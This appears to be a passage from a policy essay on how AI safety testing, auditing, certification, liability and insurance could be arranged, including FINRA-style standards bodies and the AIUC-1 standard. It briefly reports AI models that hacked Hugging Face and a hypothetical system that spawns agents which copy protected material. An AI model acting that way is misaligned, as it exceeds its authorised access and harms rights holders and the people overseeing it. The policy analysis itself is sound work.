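Vendors would still have their own costs. The companies that left MITRE's test complained about how much of their engineers' time it took, and a start-up has fewer engineers to spare than Microsoft. An unannounced test of a purchased copy would take much less, because vendors would have nothing to prepare. They would still have to fix the faults that testers found, but a mandate should encourage that kind of spending.

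A free test could also have a long queue, as FedRAMP did before its 20x reform. To limit delays, an AI testing institute could hold two rounds a year, open to every vendor, and let newcomers sell their products while they wait for their first result. The institute would need a secure budget. If the government stopped paying for new rounds, buyers would keep using the old scores, and vendors that did well in the last round would keep their advantage without being retested.

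## Would it help to change who pays for tests and who pays for failures?

Six large American AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September, agreeing to hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may do the work or what independence requires. The complaint is fair, although Desai runs an audit firm that would gain from strict entry rules.

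Governments could improve testing by paying testers in a way that ensures they don't lose money by being honest, or by making companies pay for failures, which would give the companies a reason to want honest tests.

### Assigning auditors to a handful of developers

Random assignment, pooled fees and surprise re-checks made pollution auditors in Gujarat far more honest, and the same system would suit banks. If 1,000 banks each paid $8,000 into a fund for a 40-hour test attack on their AI assistants, the fund would collect $8 million and no tester would depend on any one bank. Re-checking a fifth of the tests would cost another $1.6 million.

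Frontier AI has perhaps ten developers and, at first, about three firms that could audit them. If one of those firms designed a developer's tests and another sells that developer consulting, only the third can do the audit, so the auditor can't be chosen at random. Assignment can still keep the auditor honest, because the developer can't replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. This holds even when only one auditor is eligible, provided the developer has no veto.

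Small numbers are a bigger problem for the re-checks. With ten audits a year, re-checking a fifth means only two, and an auditor with three clients would have about an even chance of having none of its audits re-checked. The fund could afford to repeat every audit. If an audit costs $2 million and a shorter repeat costs $1 million, each developer would pay $3 million a year, less than 1% of revenue for any developer big enough to need an audit in Illinois.

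It would be harder to find someone to do the repeats. If the three firms re-check one another, each knows that the firm it embarrasses this year may re-check it next year. A government laboratory wouldn't have that problem, but the obvious American candidate, CAISI, has been unstable. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

Paying auditors for accuracy is also difficult when the answer is a judgement, because auditors who earn a bonus for agreeing with the re-checker will try to guess the re-checker's opinion. A regulator could instead have a few of the developer's staff plant faults, such as a missing safety approval or a model with one safeguard switched off, and pay auditors according to how many they find.

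A fund can't help an auditor if the developer refuses access. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose that developers commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they can't quietly withdraw either one. They would also ban AI companies from funding the standards, and put company money towards shared testing equipment instead.

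### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed what they call regulatory markets. Under their proposal, the government sets a target and licenses several private regulators, and every company must hire one of them. Each private regulator writes its own rules and checks its own clients. The government checks whether those clients meet the target, and withdraws the regulator's licence if they don't. The state and federal plans for IVOs resemble this proposal. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) treats regulatory markets as one structure in which insurers and auditors could help to govern AI.

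Suppose the target is for banks to lose no more than $1 in every $10,000 of refunds to fraud. One private regulator might require a particular filter, while another requires an employee to approve refunds over $50. If the second approach works as well and costs less, banks will switch to it, and the filter's vendor will lose its customers without anybody amending a law.

But companies would choose their own regulator, and that kind of choice made Chile's car inspectors lenient. The government would guard against this by checking results, which works better on groups of firms than on single firms. A private regulator could well have several hundred banks as clients, enough for a meaningful comparison. The comparison would still need care, because a strict regulator that took on badly run banks could look worse than a lax one with well-run clients.

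I don't think the design works for frontier developers. With ten developers and three private regulators, the government would judge each regulator on three or four companies, none of which had yet caused a catastrophe. It would have to inspect the regulators' methods instead of their results, and they could then compete by being lenient. As with IVOs, the first firms to get licences might also be hard to replace.

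### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. It would be modelled on FINRA, a self-regulator that stockbrokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces the idea to Thomas's own proposal in April and a Google framework in June.

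Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The testing body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones that developers couldn't train for.

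Most of the money would come from the industry. That is better than each developer paying its own tester, and it resembles the central fund in Gujarat. But the factories there didn't control the fund, so a lot depends on who sits on the board. Hassabis names independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and Kahn presumes that the AI companies would have seats too. Hassabis doesn't mention seats for the banks and hospitals that buy AI, or for small evaluation vendors.

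Nguyen and colleagues point out that public governors must outnumber industry governors at FINRA, though some critics worry that the public members' interests shift over time. Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups.

Start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier would be exempt, but a start-up that reached the frontier would face tests that its established rivals had helped design. Developers who let anyone download their models might struggle most, because under the plan they are expected to help fix critical flaws after release, and nobody can recall copies that people already have. The Cato Institute warns that self-regulators can shut firms out of a market. Steele (2026), writing from the other end of American politics in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, worries about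 rules that lock in a few incumbents and would accept a self-regulator only as one part of a larger system.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, as saying some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that qualified. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities lawsuits, so it may be inclined to find fault. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making Hassabis's scheme compulsory. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

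The government hasn't created either. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft order for a self-regulator circulated inside the administration but stalled. OpenAI then confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three reportedly plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, and it would certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

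That last power worries me most. An auditor who embarrassed OpenAI one year might need approval the next from a body that OpenAI helps run. If a later mandate accepted only auditors on that list, the law would protect whichever auditors the developers found easiest to work with.

### A certificate for the whole system

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, July 2026) makes the case for independent certification that buyers would value whether or not a law required it. It argues that companies that spend heavily on safety can't prove it to outsiders, so the market doesn't reward them. In a survey it cites of 56 people in venture capital, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

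Telling companies to disclose more may not help, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses reveals them to rivals and to anyone who wants to sue. It can avoid both risks by keeping quiet. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to look at what a system does in real use, including its benefits, instead of how a model scores in a laboratory.

The bank in the earlier examples would get credit for its refund limit and for employees who read their alarms, because the certifier would examine the whole assistant. But evidence from real use takes time to collect. A start-up with no customers has none, so this kind of certificate could favour incumbents unless newcomers could get a provisional one based on tests. Benefits are also hard to add up, since there is no agreed way to weigh 10,000 quicker refunds against one leaked medical bill. Someone still has to pay the certifier,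 and dubious applicants may want the certificate most, as TRUSTe's critics alleged.

### Making the company pay for the loss

Another approach is to change who is liable for failures. American banks had less cash-machine fraud than British ones when they had to refund customers unless they could prove the customer wrong. Under a federal law of 1978, an American who reports a stolen card within two business days generally loses at most $50. Congress left the banks to bear the losses and work out which precautions were worth the money, rather than requiring them to buy cameras or any other product.

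Britain went further in October 2024, when it began requiring banks to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The receiving bank therefore has a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers, which it previously had little reason to do.

A similar rule for AI would make a bank refund any money that its assistant wrongly transferred, and pay a fixed sum for each customer whose records it leaked. In the worked purchase example, a firm that bore the full $5 million loss would buy the effective product if it could recognise it. Liability doesn't help the firm recognise it, but does give the firm a reason to pay for accurate tests. Choosing correctly would save it $100,000 a year, so it would pay up to that much for a reliable test. A firm that bears only $1 million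 of the loss would pay nothing for the test, because it wouldn't buy the effective product anyway.

Card companies used a narrower version in the United States. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit of it in a shop. After that date, the shop bore the loss if the card had a chip and the shop had no chip reader. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at shops with chip readers.

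According to Federal Reserve figures, in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud online and by phone rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online fraud was probably growing anyway, but some in-person fraud must have moved there. Some shops sued the card companies, saying they had bought card readers but couldn't get them certified before the deadline.

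The card rule specified a product, and it worked because chips are hard to copy. If a legislature exempted any bank with an AI firewall from liability for AI losses, banks would buy the cheapest firewall that qualified, and customers would bear the losses from the attacks it missed.

### Where liability runs out

A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the firm in the worked example is legally responsible for the whole $5 million but would go bankrupt after paying $2 million, so it counts only the $2 million when deciding what to buy. Buying nothing costs it $200,000 a year on average, the checkbox product $230,000 and the effective product $280,000, so it buys nothing. The biggest AI developers could pay for a $1 billion accident, but no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

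Courts may also struggle to decide who is at fault. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other AI agents that copy huge amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, the user only asked for a report, and the developer can reply that it sold a general-purpose tool. Under a duty to refund, the bank's customers wouldn't have to prove fault. The bank would still have to dispute fault with its suppliers, and software contracts often cap what a supplier owes.

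The law on developers' liability is unsettled. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action because its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy is no defence.

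Companies facing this uncertainty will ask for a safe harbour, a promise that they won't be liable if they follow an approved standard. Ohio passed one in 2018 that gives companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. This rewards companies for having a programme, but it also makes compliance valuable as an excuse again, which is why the firm in the worked example switched to the checkbox product. A legislature that wants a safe harbour could limit it to companies that have recently withstood an unannounced attack, and still hold them liable for refunds.

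### What insurers can and can't see

A company that fears a large loss will buy insurance, and an insurer that can recognise good protection will charge well-protected customers less. The third and fourth columns are for the same firm with full liability, leaving out the insurer's own costs. The third shows what the firm pays in total if its premium matches its risk. The fourth shows the total if the insurer can't tell its customers apart and charges them all $325,000.

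| Purchase | Price of product | Total, premium matches risk | Total, same premium for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $500,000 | $325,000 |
| Checkbox product | $50,000 | $500,000 | $375,000 |
| Effective product | $200,000 | $400,000 | $525,000 |

The firm buys the effective product if its premium accurately reflects its risk. If the premium is the same whatever the firm buys, it buys nothing, so insurance has made matters worse. The insurer might then require "an AI firewall", and the firm would buy the checkbox product, the same result as under the bad mandate.

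Tomei and colleagues are hopeful about insurance, and give the example of commercial landlords who installed new roofs after their premiums rose. But an insurer can inspect a roof more easily than a customer's cybersecurity. In a 2019 study of policies that American cyber insurers had filed with state regulators, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues found that many charged a flat rate. The more sophisticated insurers adjusted their prices using a questionnaire that the customer filled in.

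Insurers use questionnaires because they are cheap. A small company's premium might be $3,000, which won't pay for an $8,000 test, and an insurer that requires a demanding inspection can lose customers to one with a two-page form. The answers can also be wrong. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the company had said it used multi-factor login for administrators and remote access but used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

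Insurers can still learn from claims records. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaires with their claims. Clients that "hardened" their computers, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were almost six times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor login helped only modestly, and only where clients used it everywhere that mattered. The insurer Coalition found that customers with a certain Cisco firewall exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. Careful companies probably do more hardening and expose fewer old devices, which would explain some of these differences. Even so, the best result came from hardening, which companies mostly do themselves, and a well-known security product was associated with more claims.

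AI insurers have much less data, and with only a few claims a year, luck could easily hide the difference between an effective product and one that only meets the formal requirements. By the time an insurer had enough claims to tell them apart, both products might have changed.

Shared models create a worse problem, which Tomei and colleagues acknowledge. If 1,000 banks each have an independent 1% chance of a loss each year, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever get more than 25. If all the banks rent the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a flaw affecting them all, the average is still ten. But the insurer will have no claims in most years and 1,000 in a bad year, which could bankrupt it. By late 2025 some large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude many AI claims from their policies.

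Insurance could help small vendors, because a bank that worries whether a start-up could pay for a failure might accept an insurer's promise to pay. But insurers can draw up lists of approved products. In 2019 a group of insurers working with Marsh selected 17 security products from more than 150, and companies that used those products could qualify for better terms.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, is trying to combine testing with insurance. Its AIUC-1 standard, launched in 2025, covers AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The standard has more than 50 requirements, with a yearly audit and technical tests every three months. In Fortune (2025), one of the founders cites insurers' role in creating product-safety laboratories and car crash tests, and says that Toyota does not do the crash testing itself.

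Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* finds some familiar weaknesses. The company seeking certification decides which of its agents to submit and which tools and data to include, and it chooses its own auditor. Some requirements on safety and social harm can be met with documents alone. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells the insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's staff also help applicants fix the gaps they find, and the process typically takes four to eight weeks.

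On Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, the company argues that insurance gives the tester a stake in the result, because a bad certificate would cost it money in claims. This is a better argument than most certifiers can make, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears, because the insurance runs through the Lloyd's of London market.

As an invented example, suppose AIUC makes $20,000 from certifying an agent and insuring it for $1 million, and that a weak agent has a 9% yearly chance of a full claim instead of 4%. Passing the weak agent adds $50,000 a year in expected claims. If AIUC bore all of that, it would lose money by passing the agent. If other insurers bore nine tenths, AIUC's extra cost would be $5,000 and it would still make money. AIUC would face no claims if a company took the certificate without the policy, and no insurer counts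 harm to outsiders that its policy doesn't cover.

The technical tests are the best part of the scheme. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI products had earned the certificate after more than 900 of them, including prompt injection attacks, but the number of tests doesn't show how hard they were.

AIUC-1 could become another formality if large buyers start to ask for the certificate without reading the report. It already has a route to those buyers. The first approved auditor was Schellman, Desai's firm, which also assesses companies for PCI DSS and FedRAMP, and the American accountants' professional body now offers AIUC-1 alongside its own SOC 2 reports. Accountants who already visit a company every year could easily sell it one more certificate.

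No law requires AIUC-1, so a buyer who distrusts it can ask for something else. A mandate that named it would remove that choice and give one start-up control over the standard, the tests and much of the insurance. A mandate could instead accept any insurer's policy that covered customers' losses up to a fixed amount, and require every insurer to report its claims and the safeguards involved to a public database. Rival insurers could then check whether agents certified under AIUC-1 fail less often, and a new insurer could set prices without first collecting claims for ten years.
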